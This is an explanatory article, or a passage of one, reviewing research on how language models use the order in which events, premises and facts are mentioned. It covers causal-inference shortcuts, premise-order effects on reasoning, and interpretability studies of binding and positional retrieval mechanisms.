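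The same study found a matching preference in models, which gave slightly higher probabilities to stories told in the order of events than to versions with the sentences rearranged. The preference disappeared when the text contained an explicit "before" or "after". An earlier paper, *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021), had models fill a gap with either "before" or "after". At the start of a sentence they strongly preferred "after", which puts the events in order. In the middle, where "before" would do the same, they were about evenly split. The preference at the start may therefore only reflect that more sentences start with "After" than with "Before". In any case, preferring one way of telling a story isn't an error.

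### Flashbacks

*Burn After Reading* (2025) tested models that take both images and text on statements about the order of events in a series of pictures. Average scores were 63.8 for statements with "before" and 59.6 for statements with "after". The researchers see some evidence that models do better on statements that mention events in the order the pictures show them. But the word changed along with the order of mention, so "after" may simply be the harder word.

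A more recent test, *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), asked four models how pairs of events in longer stories relate in time. It used Allen's interval algebra, which has 13 possible relations between two stretches of time, so a score well under 50% can still be better than guessing. The table shows accuracy on pairs in which one event comes entirely before the other.

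| Model | Story names the earlier event first | Story names the later event first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini | 45.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen | 25.7% | 17.5% |

All four models did worse when the story told the events in reverse order. On these reversed pairs, about three quarters of the wrong answers from DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini matched the order of telling, as an order shortcut would produce. For Qwen, the share was 47%.

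However, the models also received a list of the events, and each question followed the order of that list. "After" was the right answer exactly when the list put the later event first, so a model could go wrong by relying on the list rather than the story. A regression that controlled for the right answer found no significant effect of reversal, but the researchers explain that it couldn't have found one, because controlling for the right answer also fixes the list order.

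They then varied the order of the list and the order of the story separately. Accuracy generally dropped only when both put the later event first. The exception was Gemini, which did badly whenever the list reversed the events, scoring 37.5% and 23.2% under the two story orders. This suggests that it relied on the list. So there is some evidence that recent models take order of mention for order of time, but mostly when a second cue suggests the same order. Flashbacks are also harder to read in general, since they tend to change tense and scene.

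### Numbered events

Another problem in testing whether a model mistakes order for cause is that the model may already know the answer. It can say that smoking causes cancer because it has read that claim many times. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi and colleagues avoided this by teaching a model about the timing of invented events, the numbered ones mentioned earlier with the four-cell test.

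A program generated a causal graph, a diagram of 100 events with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. It sorted the events into 12 types and put the types in order of time, so that every cause came before its effects. Many events also came before unrelated ones. The program then wrote 40,000 short scenarios containing statements such as "event67 occurred prior to event71". These statements gave the timing of events but never mentioned causes.

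The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on each of two training datasets. One dataset always named the earlier of two events first, as in "X happened before Y", and the other always named the later event first.

The test covered pairs in which X really was a direct cause of Y. For each pair, the researchers compared three options: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither causes the other. They didn't ask the model a question. Instead, they wrote each option as several sentences, all ending in an event number, and calculated how probable the model found that last number after the rest of the sentence. The score of an option was the average:

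score = (1 / |T|) × Σ p(last event number | rest of the sentence),

where T is the set of sentences for that option. For "event1 causally affects event2", for example, the relevant quantity is the probability of "2" after "event1 causally affects event". Looking only at the last number stops longer sentences from scoring lower just because they contain more words. The option with the highest score counted as the model's answer, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

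| Training statements | Test wording | "X causes Y" (or "Y is caused by X") chosen | Same test with unrelated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | X first | 92.59% | 98.14% |
| X first | Y first | 1.85% | 0.92% |
| Y first | X first | 0% | 0% |
| Y first | Y first | 100% | 100% |

All of these models had learned that X came before Y, and in each row the correct answer was that X caused Y. They chose it only when the test named the events in the same order as the training statements. A model trained on "X happened before Y" correctly favoured "X causes Y" over "Y causes X", but it also favoured "X is caused by Y" over "Y is caused by X", which reverses cause and effect. Joshi and colleagues call this the position heuristic.

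The last column comes from a control in which the researchers replaced the causal phrases with non-causal ones, such as "X is related to Y". The pattern stayed the same, so the word "causes" contributed little to the original result.

Using a larger model didn't help, as the versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters also followed the order of the training statements. When the researchers put Y first in about one training statement in ten and X first in the rest, the gap between the two test wordings narrowed, so the model needed some reversed statements but not an even split.

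### A belief about causes, or a habit of recall?

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the models infer causes from the order of mention, but their measure allows a simpler explanation. Repeated training on "event67 preceded event71" teaches a model to produce 71 after 67, but not 67 after 71. Scoring "event67 causes event71" requires the first kind of recall, and scoring "event71 is caused by event67" requires the second. The model could therefore produce every figure in the table by recalling which number tends to follow which, without associating either event with a cause. The reversal curse shows similar one-way recall, in that models trained on "A is B" often fail to produce A when given B.

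One of the researchers' own controls bears on this. They wrote every option in both orders and averaged the scores:

| Option | Wording with X first | Wording with Y first |
|---|---|---|
| X is the cause | "X causes Y" | "Y is caused by X" |
| Y is the cause | "X is caused by Y" | "Y causes X" |

A model trained with X first can easily complete the left-hand wordings but has difficulty with the right-hand ones. Each option includes one wording of each kind, so recall alone favours neither. A model that had learned to treat X as the cause should still choose the first option more often. The model chose that option only 23.14% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. The reported percentages fit a test of 108 pairs, which would mean 25 correct choices, compared with 36 from guessing.

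The result gives no sign of a belief that X causes Y, and it fits the recall explanation well. It isn't quite conclusive, because the easy wordings have much higher probabilities and dominate the average, which could hide a weak belief. A better test would require an answer that isn't an event number, such as "yes" or "no".

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The training statements said whether two events had happened in the same place, always naming X first, and the test used pairs with no causal link. When the test wording also put X first, the model chose "X causes Y" for 90.5% of pairs and correctly chose no causal relation for 3.0%. When the options appeared in both orders, it was right 68% of the time. If the model had learned from the order of mention that X was the cause, its answer should not have changed so easily.

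The amount of repetition mattered too. With only 4,500 scenarios to learn from, the effect was clear in one direction only:

| Training statements, 4,500 scenarios | Test with X first | Test with Y first |
|---|---|---|
| X first | 52.77% | 35.18% |
| Y first | 3.70% | 94.44% |

The gap between matching and non-matching test orders was also larger for pairs that appeared more often in training, as expected if the model was memorising sequences.

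The habit can still do harm. Joshi and colleagues consider a researcher who trains a model on medical journals and uses it to look for causes. If the researcher infers causes from the probabilities the model gives to sentences, the answers may reflect the journals' wording, even if the model has no representation of causes. The experiment doesn't establish that the same model would give the wrong cause if asked directly.

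### Earlier, therefore the cause

Joshi and colleagues next removed the order cue by naming X first in some training statements and Y first in others, so that the models could learn that X happened earlier without also learning to mention it first. The models still tended to choose "X causes Y".

This is the *post hoc* fallacy, from the Latin for "after this, therefore because of this". A cock crows before sunrise, but doesn't make the sun rise. It resembles the position heuristic, and the two can lead to the same answer, but they start from different information:

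| Training statement | Position heuristic | *Post hoc* fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | Favours sentences with X first | X caused Y |
| "Y followed X" | Favours sentences with Y first | X caused Y |

A model that commits the fallacy has understood both statements and correctly worked out that X came earlier, but it then concludes from the timing alone that X caused Y. Timing can only rule causes out. If X came before Y, then Y didn't cause X, but X may or may not have caused Y.

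The models were fairly good at inferring that a later event, Y, did not cause an earlier one, X. After training with mixed order, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly favoured "Y does not cause X" over "Y causes X" for 76.85% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. However, it also chose "X causes Y", which timing alone does not support, from the three options more often than the 33.3% expected by chance. This tendency grew with model size, up to 70 billion parameters.

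Beating chance is weak evidence in that second result, because a model that correctly ruled out "Y causes X" and then guessed between the remaining two options would choose "X causes Y" half the time. The paper's alternative test, which offered only "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", is more convincing. The 7-billion-parameter model chose "X causes Y" for 71.29% of pairs, against 50% by chance.

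The scoring is also a little odd, because the test pairs are the same ones as before and X really does cause Y in all of them. Choosing "X causes Y" counted as correct in the experiments on order but as an error here, because the training statements didn't justify it. That is a fair way to test reasoning, but it doesn't show how often the models would invent causal links between unrelated events. Measuring that would have required testing unrelated pairs with a known order in time.

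Fine-tuning could also reduce the fallacy. When the researchers added statements to the training data that certain events did or did not cause others, the model became more likely to answer "no causal relation" for pairs whose causal relation wasn't stated there. Since those pairs did have a causal link, the model had become less likely to infer causes rather than better at finding them.

The models did no better with evidence that does support a cause. Some training data stated that Y would not have happened without X and that Y had no other causes, which implies that X caused Y. The 7-billion-parameter model gave that answer for 28.70% of pairs, slightly below chance, and the larger models did no better than chance either. The models gave it far more often from timing alone, which doesn't justify it.

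### Premises out of order

The order of an argument's premises doesn't affect whether its conclusion follows. "If A then B", "If B then C" and "A is true" imply C in any order. But when the premises aren't in the order the proof uses them, a reader has to go back and look for the next step instead of drawing each conclusion right away. A model might therefore use the next premise in the text as the next step of the proof.

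In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested four models on logic problems with made-up words, such as "If fum, then wozz". Each problem gave some facts about Alice and some rules, and the model had to prove a conclusion step by step. The proofs needed between 4 and 12 rules, and some problems also included 5 or 10 irrelevant rules. There were 200 problems for each proof length, each in 15 versions, for a total of 27,000. An answer counted as correct only if the whole proof was valid.

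The researchers described each ordering with Kendall's tau (τ), which compares every possible pair of rules:

τ = (pairs in proof order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs.

It is 1 when the rules are in proof order, −1 when that order is fully reversed, and near 0 when the rules are thoroughly mixed. At 0.5, about three quarters of the pairs are in proof order. The table shows accuracy on proofs with 12 rules and no irrelevant information.

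| Model | Proof order (τ = 1) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | Reversed (τ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the list moved further from proof order, as expected if it used the rules in the order it read them. GPT-4-turbo did better with the rules fully reversed than with most of them in proof order. It may have been able to work from the conclusion back to the facts, a standard method of proof that suits a reversed list.

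The errors support the idea that models followed the order of the text. PaLM 2-L invented a fact in 8.5% of its answers when the rules were in proof order and in 30.0% when they were reversed. For GPT-4-turbo the share rose from 1.5% to 12.5%. Chen and colleagues explain that the models tended to apply whichever rule came next in the text, and sometimes made up the missing fact to continue when the rule's condition hadn't yet been proved.

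The location of the relevant rules in the prompt doesn't explain the drop. In problems with 8 relevant rules and 10 irrelevant ones, the researchers put the relevant rules in a block at the beginning, middle or end. PaLM 2-L scored 67% or 68% in all three places when the block was in proof order, and 39% or 40% when it was reversed.

Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 school arithmetic problems and checked by hand that the answers stayed the same. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills and loses 10 of them on the way home. He then spends half of the rest, triples what is left and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. He starts with 50 bills, gets home with 40 and ends up with 240 five-dollar bills. The reordered version mentions the loss last but still places it on the way home. All four models got this version wrong. One response subtracted the 10 lost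 bills at the end, from 300 five-dollar bills, and gave 290.

In making this error, the model mistakes order of mention for order of time. The error accounted for 45% of GPT-4-turbo's mistakes on reordered problems it had solved in their original form, though that is only about nine problems. For the other models, the share was between 21.6% and 34.8%.

| Model | Original problems | Reordered problems |
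|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% |

These drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary change of order. For the rewritten problems, the researchers had a program try different orderings until a model failed, then used that ordering if the correct answer hadn't changed. The results therefore show that some orderings hurt performance, but they don't measure the effect of a random one. The logic problems don't have this weakness, because a program generated their orderings without using the models' answers.

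Later work found that premise order affects models' answers, but that no one order is always better. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the problems paired a general premise, such as one about birds, with a specific one about a particular bird. On one kind of problem, Code Llama 13B went from 0% to about 80% when the specific premise came first, while GPT-4 Turbo got worse. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used problems that tempt people into particular mistakes and found that reversing the premises made most of the models less likely to make those mistakes. No single rule about the first premise would produce all of these changes.

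### Answering without written steps

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) studied models that had to give the answer directly, whereas the models in Chen and colleagues' logic problems wrote out their proofs. Lin, Xie and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on arithmetic problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b", where the answer is the value of the final variable.

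When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model learned to solve every test problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, although it had never trained on problems that long. The researchers examined its internal activity and found that it worked out one result after another. But its success depended on the order of the equations. As the researchers point out, the variable it needed always came from the previous equation, so it didn't need to keep track of the variables.

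Training on shuffled equations removed that cue, and the model learned a different shortcut. Its accuracy on five-step problems was only 43% with the equations in order, 38% in reverse and 37% in random order, so order now made little difference. Accuracy depended instead on whether a variable came after a minus sign.

In the example above, a model can ignore the variables and calculate 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which gives the correct answer, 9. If the second equation is "b = 3 − a", the answer is −1 and this shortcut fails. On five-step problems in calculation order, accuracy fell from 92% when no equation subtracted a variable to 20% when one did and 4% when two did. Shuffling the equations had taught the model to ignore their order without teaching it to calculate each one as written.

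Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B when they told these models to answer three-step problems directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both later equations subtracted a variable, whatever their order, and order had a much smaller effect.

### Reasoning models

A model that writes at length before answering can first put the premises in a better order. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) tested open models on lists of conditions with two alternatives each, such as "either a is on the Blue team or b is on the Red team". The models had to decide whether all the conditions could hold together and, if so, give an arrangement that satisfied them.

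The researchers tested four models (two versions of Phi-4-reasoning, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B) on problems whose conditions appeared either in the order a program had built them or in random order. Order had a statistically significant effect in all four families of problems, though the evidence was weaker in one. Shuffling helped in another family, where pairs of conditions forced two items to match or to differ. The researchers suggest that keeping related conditions together led the models to settle too early on a wrong idea of the problem.

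They also moved a single condition that linked two otherwise separate groups. If the models had worked through the list from top to bottom, they should have had to revise earlier choices when this condition came late. Its position made no significant difference, possibly because the models often began by restating the conditions as an unordered set.

Reasoning models can therefore still be sensitive to order, but the results don't suggest that they simply treat the next premise as the next step. The number of conditions had a very large effect. On one family of problems, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 91.7% with 5 conditions to 40.0% with 100. The study didn't include the leading commercial models of 2026, so it can't show whether they share this sensitivity.

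Ideally, a model's answer would not change with the order of the premises, but this doesn't mean that the model has to lose track of the order. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models problems such as finding G(F(3)) from a list containing F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 along with irrelevant rules. Each of 100 problems appeared in the same 50 orderings. Tao then measured how distinctly the models' internal representations separated one ordering from another, using a ratio:

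separation = variation between the averages for different orderings / variation among problems in the same ordering.

The more accurate models separated the orderings more. The rank correlation between accuracy and separation was 0.86 in the easiest of three settings, 0.73 with more irrelevant rules and 0.62 with an extra calculation step. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put the models in the same order.) After Tao controlled for model size, the last correlation fell to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant.

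The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The finding is only a correlation, so recording the order may not explain the better models' accuracy. Still, a model has to track where each rule is to find the one required next.

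## How models use order of mention to retrieve facts from a text

To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to keep track of who loves what, which researchers call binding. Storing only the words "Pete", "jam", "Ann" and "pie" isn't enough. General knowledge doesn't help either, since another text may pair the same words differently.

The model therefore needs a way to get from the question to the right clause. It could look for the clause by content, as the one about pie, or by position, as the second one. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), the source of this example, is one of several studies that examine the inner workings of models to find out which method they use. Much of the evidence suggests they use position. But position here means the order of whole facts in a text, and a model can use that order without inferring from it who did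 what.

### Copying a state from one run into another

A language model passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a new list of numbers for the token, called its hidden state. In the models discussed here, a token's state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, and the last token's state determines the next word.

To find out what a state contains, researchers copy it from one run into another. They run the model on one text and save a state, then run it on a second text and replace the corresponding state with the saved one. If the answer changes, the state carried information that the answer depends on, and the new answer helps show what that information was.

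Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Asked where Bob lives, the model should answer "Bangkok". They then took another text with different people and countries and copied the model's internal state for its first country over the state for "France". The model now placed Alice in the new country and still placed Bob in Thailand. The copied state must have carried something that tied it to Alice, even though she wasn't in the text it came from. The new country resembled France in being the first country mentioned in its text.

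The model could have linked each person to a country by the tokens' positions, which it records along with the words. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt altered the recorded positions so that the two people, or the two countries, appeared to have traded places, but the answers hardly changed. They conclude that the model attaches a tag, which they call a binding ID, to its internal state for each person and country. The first person and the first country get one tag, the second person and the second country get another, and the model answers by matching tags.

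They also proposed a simple form for the tags. If a is a country and k is the number of its pair, then

state(a, k) = content(a) + tag(k).

Subtracting the first country's state from the second's leaves the difference between their tags plus the difference between the countries themselves. Averaging over 500 texts with varying countries cancels out the difference between countries. The researchers could then swap the two tags by adding the difference between them to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's. The table shows accuracy measured against the original text, so a score near zero means that the model paired each person with the other's country.

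| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers, because the tags matched again. Adding random numbers of the same overall size had almost no effect.

Tags estimated from one task can also work on another. In texts with three people, tags estimated from questions about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals, compared with 33% for guessing. The mechanism isn't universal, because Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different method. Tags also have to differ enough for the model to tell the pairs apart. When the researchers gave two pairs nearly the same tag, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the same as choosing between them at random.

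### From a number to a drink

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the order-of-mention index from the facts in a story to the model's answer. In the stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers found that the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second, with labels they call ordering IDs.

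A footnote works in a similar way. The number in the text is the pointer, the same number at the foot of the page is the address, and the note beside it is the payload. In the model, the drink's state holds the address and the payload. When the model reaches the question, it works out the number it needs and looks back for the state with the matching address. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. They suggest that this method suits a model that reads from left to right, because it has to store facts before it reaches the question that determines which one it needs.

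One of their experiments shows that the model identifies the drink's place in the order of mention before it retrieves the drink itself. In the original story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and the answer is "coffee". In another story, Carla comes first and has tea, so the answer is "tea". The researchers ran the model on both stories and copied the state of the last token from the tea story into the original one. If that state held the drink, the model should say "tea". If it held only "the first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and say "beer", which is the wrong answer for both stories.

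Llama 3 70B output "beer" when the copied state came from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when it came from a layer after 56. The state therefore contains an order number in the earlier layers and the drink identified by that number in the later ones. All 80 test cases were ones that the model answers correctly when no state is copied, so this use of order is part of how it gets the answer right.

### Three ways to find the tea

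Two characters are easy to keep apart by number. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wanted to know whether the method still works in longer lists, and they compared it with two alternatives. Take the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" A model could find the answer by any of three mechanisms:

- Positional: the question concerns the fourth clause, so take the food or drink in the fourth clause.
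- Lexical: the question names Tim, so take whatever goes with Tim.
- Reflexive: follow a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea".

All of them give "tea", so we can't tell them apart from the answer alone. The researchers made them give different answers by copying in the last token's state from a second run, where the text was "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea" and the question was about Ann.

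| Mechanism | What the copied state carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second clause | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the copied state had no effect, the answer would remain "tea".

The reflexive mechanism helps a model answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" In the text, "Ann" comes before "pie", and the model's state at each word can't draw on later words, so the model can't store "pie" with "Ann" for later use. Instead, it can store a pointer to "Ann" with "pie".

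The model may have answered "pie" in the table simply because the researchers copied the finished answer from the second run, which was also "pie". To check, they changed Ann's food in the second text to cod, which the original text doesn't mention. The model answered "cod" when they copied the state from the layer after the usual one, but not when they copied it from the usual layer. So the state at the usual layer contained a pointer, which had nothing to refer to in the original text.

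Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. They ran all ten of their tasks on only two of the models, and two of the tasks on the other seven. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, as if the mechanism indicated the position only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more exact, and which of the two contributed more depended on whether the answer was at the end or the beginning of its group.

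The experiment shows which mechanism determines the model's answer when researchers make the three point to different groups, so the 20% is not an accuracy figure. In an ordinary text, all three point to the same group, and a model that tracks position poorly can still answer correctly from the name.

### How the three combine

To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that gives each group i in the list a score:

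score(i) = w_pos × N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex × 1(i = L) + w_ref × 1(i = R).

P, L and R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and each w is a weight. The term 1(i = L) equals 1 for group L and 0 for every other group, so the lexical mechanism supports exactly one group, as does the reflexive one. N is a bell curve centred on P, so the positional mechanism also gives some support to P's neighbours. The curve's width, σ, depends on P and is larger when P is in the middle of the list.

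The paper's summary reports that this formula estimates the model's output with "95% agreement". This is a similarity score of 0.95 between two sets of probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, not the share of answers that match. Giving every group the same probability scores 0.50. A formula that assigns all the probability to position P scores 0.44, because that position is so often wrong and the formula leaves no probability for the others.

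Position is an important signal even in long lists, where it is vague. Leaving the positional term out of the fit lowered the score to about 0.67, a larger drop than leaving out either of the other terms. Replacing the bell curve with a single exact position lowered it to 0.85. These scores come from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, on one task, though the researchers report similar trends for a Qwen model and other tasks.

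Gur-Arieh and colleagues then put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. As the text grew to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened. Information about position almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. This is plausible, but the experiment measures what happens after copying a state, not how often the model fails on such texts by itself.

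### An address for each fact

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, a preprint from October 2026, examined the state a model is in after reading the question and before answering. Given "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear.", how does this state change when the question switches from what Alice eats to what Bob eats? Zhou's hypothesis is

query state = context offset + fact address + error.

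The context offset is the same for all questions about a given text. The fact address depends only on whether the question concerns the first fact, the second or a later one, and it is the same in every text. If the error is small, the hypothesis makes a sharp prediction. Subtracting the state for Alice's question from the state for Bob's removes the context offset and leaves

change = address of fact 2 − address of fact 1.

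This difference should be the same for any names and foods. If the text puts Bob's fact first, switching from Alice to Bob should produce the exact opposite difference. If the state recorded the person's name instead, reversing the order of the facts should not change the difference.

Zhou calls the average change over many texts the ordinal vector. He compares directions using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. With new names, the change had an average cosine of 0.93 with the ordinal vector in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B. When Zhou reversed the facts, the cosines were −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85.

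The error term is sizable in some models. A fact's place in the order of mention explained 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen and 49% in Llama, but only 29% in Gemma. The name in the question explained nearly all of the variation in the first layer and almost none at the layers Zhou chose for the main tests, so the model appears to start with the name, use it to find the fact's address, and then fetch the content.

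### Counting facts or counting names

In most of these lists, the second fact is about the second name, so an apparent address for the second fact could instead be an address for the second person. Zhou distinguished the two with a list in which the first two people share a food: Alice and Bob eat the apple, Carol the pear, Dave the plum and Emma the fig. Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact.

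On questions where the order of facts differs from the order of names, the state was closer to the fact's address than to the address predicted by the order of names in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama. Zhou also ruled out a simpler measure, the distance in tokens between the fact and the question, because the ordinal vector still mostly followed the number of facts after filler was added.

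Another experiment tested whether the address affects the answer. In a list that begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", Zhou asked about Petra and added the ordinal vector for moving from the first fact to the second. If the model uses the address, it should answer "amaranth", although the question names Petra. Each list had four facts, so an edit that only ruled out the original answer would leave three others. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended answer.

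| Edit | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector from other texts, applied to lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Same vector, applied to short paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |
| Model's own state for the other question, in lists | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

The last row shows the most that replacing this one state can change the answer. Random changes the same size as the ordinal vector produced the intended answer in at most 0.01% of cases in the lists and none in the paragraphs, so even Llama's 36.2% is a real effect. But the gap between Llama's 36.2% and 91.9% means that a shared address accounts for only part of what the model uses.

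Zhou claims that models find a fact by its order and not by the name, which is somewhat more than this experiment shows. The vector is an average over texts whose names don't appear in the new list, so information about any particular name mostly averages out, and what remains would match no name in the new text. The experiment therefore had little chance of detecting a lexical mechanism, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues deliberately reused the same names. The two studies agree that order is one way models retrieve a fact, and Zhou accepts that models also use the other two in long lists.

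### Why later facts are harder to tell apart

Zhou found that in lists of up to eight facts, the distance between consecutive addresses shrinks along the list. In eight-fact lists, the distance between the last two addresses was 44% of the distance between the first two in Qwen, 13% in Gemma and 25% in Llama. The closely spaced later addresses resemble the tags that Feng and Steinhardt made too similar for LLaMA to distinguish.

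Zhou's model of the effect assumes that the address contains random noise and that the model retrieves whichever fact has the nearest address. If two addresses are a distance d apart and the noise has standard deviation σ, the chance that the noise carries a state past the halfway point to its neighbour is

P(Z > d / 2σ),

where Z follows the standard bell curve. Suppose that the first two addresses are 4σ apart. The chance of confusing them is then about 2%. Addresses only a quarter as far apart, as at the end of Llama's chain, have a chance of about 31%. The starting distance is invented, but it shows how quickly errors grow as the addresses move together.

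The measurements fit this account fairly well. After allowing for differences between models, the distance from a fact's address to the nearest other address explained 82% of the variation in how often the ordinal vector reached that fact. In Qwen, the vector reached the first fact in 82% to 95% of cases, depending on the length of the list. Its average success rate across all facts fell from 75.6% with four facts to 33.7% with eight.

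In the same lists, though, the model's own state for the other question still worked well. The states must contain further information that helps separate crowded facts and that Zhou's average vector leaves out. Crowding may contribute to poor retrieval from the middle of long texts, as Zhou suggests, but lists of eight short facts can't establish that.

### From names to order during training

The developers of OLMo-2-7B published copies of the model saved at different stages of pre-training, so Zhou could trace when the addresses appeared. The table gives the cosine after reversing the facts, the highest share of variation that order of mention explained at any layer, and the share of questions answered correctly.

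| Training tokens | Cosine after reversal | Variation explained by order | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.98 | 0% | 1.3% |
| 17 billion | 0.25 | 29% | 24.9% |
| 42 billion | −0.61 | 52% | 50.0% |
| 210 billion | −0.74 | 74% | 67.4% |
| Released model | −0.78 | 71% | 92.4% |

After 5 billion tokens of training, switching the question from Alice to Bob changed the model's state in the same way whichever of them the text mentioned first, as expected if the state recorded the name. By 42 billion tokens, swapping the order of mention nearly reversed the effect, as expected if the state recorded order. The effect of order was already visible at 17 billion tokens, when the model's answers were no better than random guesses among the four foods. These results come from a single training run of one model, and the layers where the addresses worked kept shifting until the end of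 training.

Zhou's evidence comes from one new, single-author preprint. Zhou tested open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on templated lists, and required them to answer in a few words. Prakash and colleagues tested larger models, up to Llama 3.1 405B, but on stories with only two characters. Copying states requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models.

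### The first-mention advantage in people

People also retrieve the first person mentioned in a sentence more easily. *Accessing Sentence Participants* (Gernsbacher and Hargreaves, 1988) reports seven experiments on this effect. Subjects read a sentence and then decided whether a given word had been in it. They responded considerably faster to the name of the person mentioned first than to the name of the person mentioned second.

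In *Building and Accessing Clausal Representations*, Gernsbacher, Hargreaves and Beeman (1989) compare the advantage of first mention with a finding that seems to contradict it, that people also have easier access to whatever the most recent clause mentions. Together the two effects favour the beginning and the end, much as the positional mechanism does in a list of 20 groups. Zhou compares the models' strong preference for the first fact with human memory for lists, since people also remember early items best.

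The results may be similar only in the shape of the curve. The psychologists timed people's responses to names, while Zhou counted how often an artificial edit reached a fact. A model also keeps the states of all earlier tokens available, whereas a person who has finished a sentence has to rely on memory.

It is unclear how much of the human effect is due to order, because the first person mentioned in an English sentence is usually also its subject and often its topic. *The influence of information status on pronoun resolution in Mandarin Chinese* (2015) separated these factors by comparing sentences with different word orders and measuring brain responses to a later pronoun. Being mentioned first made no difference unless the first noun was also the topic. *Resolution of Null and Overt Pronouns in Catalan* (2026) describes a long disagreement over whether readers connect pronouns with the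 first-mentioned noun or with the subject. Readers can also recognise the first name faster without thinking that person did everything in the sentence.

### Order as an index and order as meaning

An order index can work like a library's shelf number, which leads a reader to a book without describing its contents. The model uses the question to find a place in the text and takes the answer from there. Reordering the facts shows whether a model is doing this or relying on a shortcut.

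| Text | "Who loves pie?" answered through the index | Answered with the first person named |
|---|---|---|
| Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. | Second clause: Ann (right) | Pete (wrong) |
| Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. | First clause: Ann (right) | Ann (right) |

The index still works after the change because it moves with the fact. Zhou's models behaved this way, since their states reversed when the facts did. Without any edits, they correctly answered at least 99.9% of the questions about lists in which two people share a food. A model can therefore depend heavily on order of mention without making the errors that an order shortcut causes.

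One reason to worry about the index is that it can be noisy. If a model retrieves the twelfth fact instead of the eleventh, its answer depends on where the writer happened to put the fact, which shouldn't matter. These errors still differ from those of a shortcut, because the model is applying a sound rule imprecisely, so its wrong answers come from neighbouring facts rather than from whichever fact comes first.

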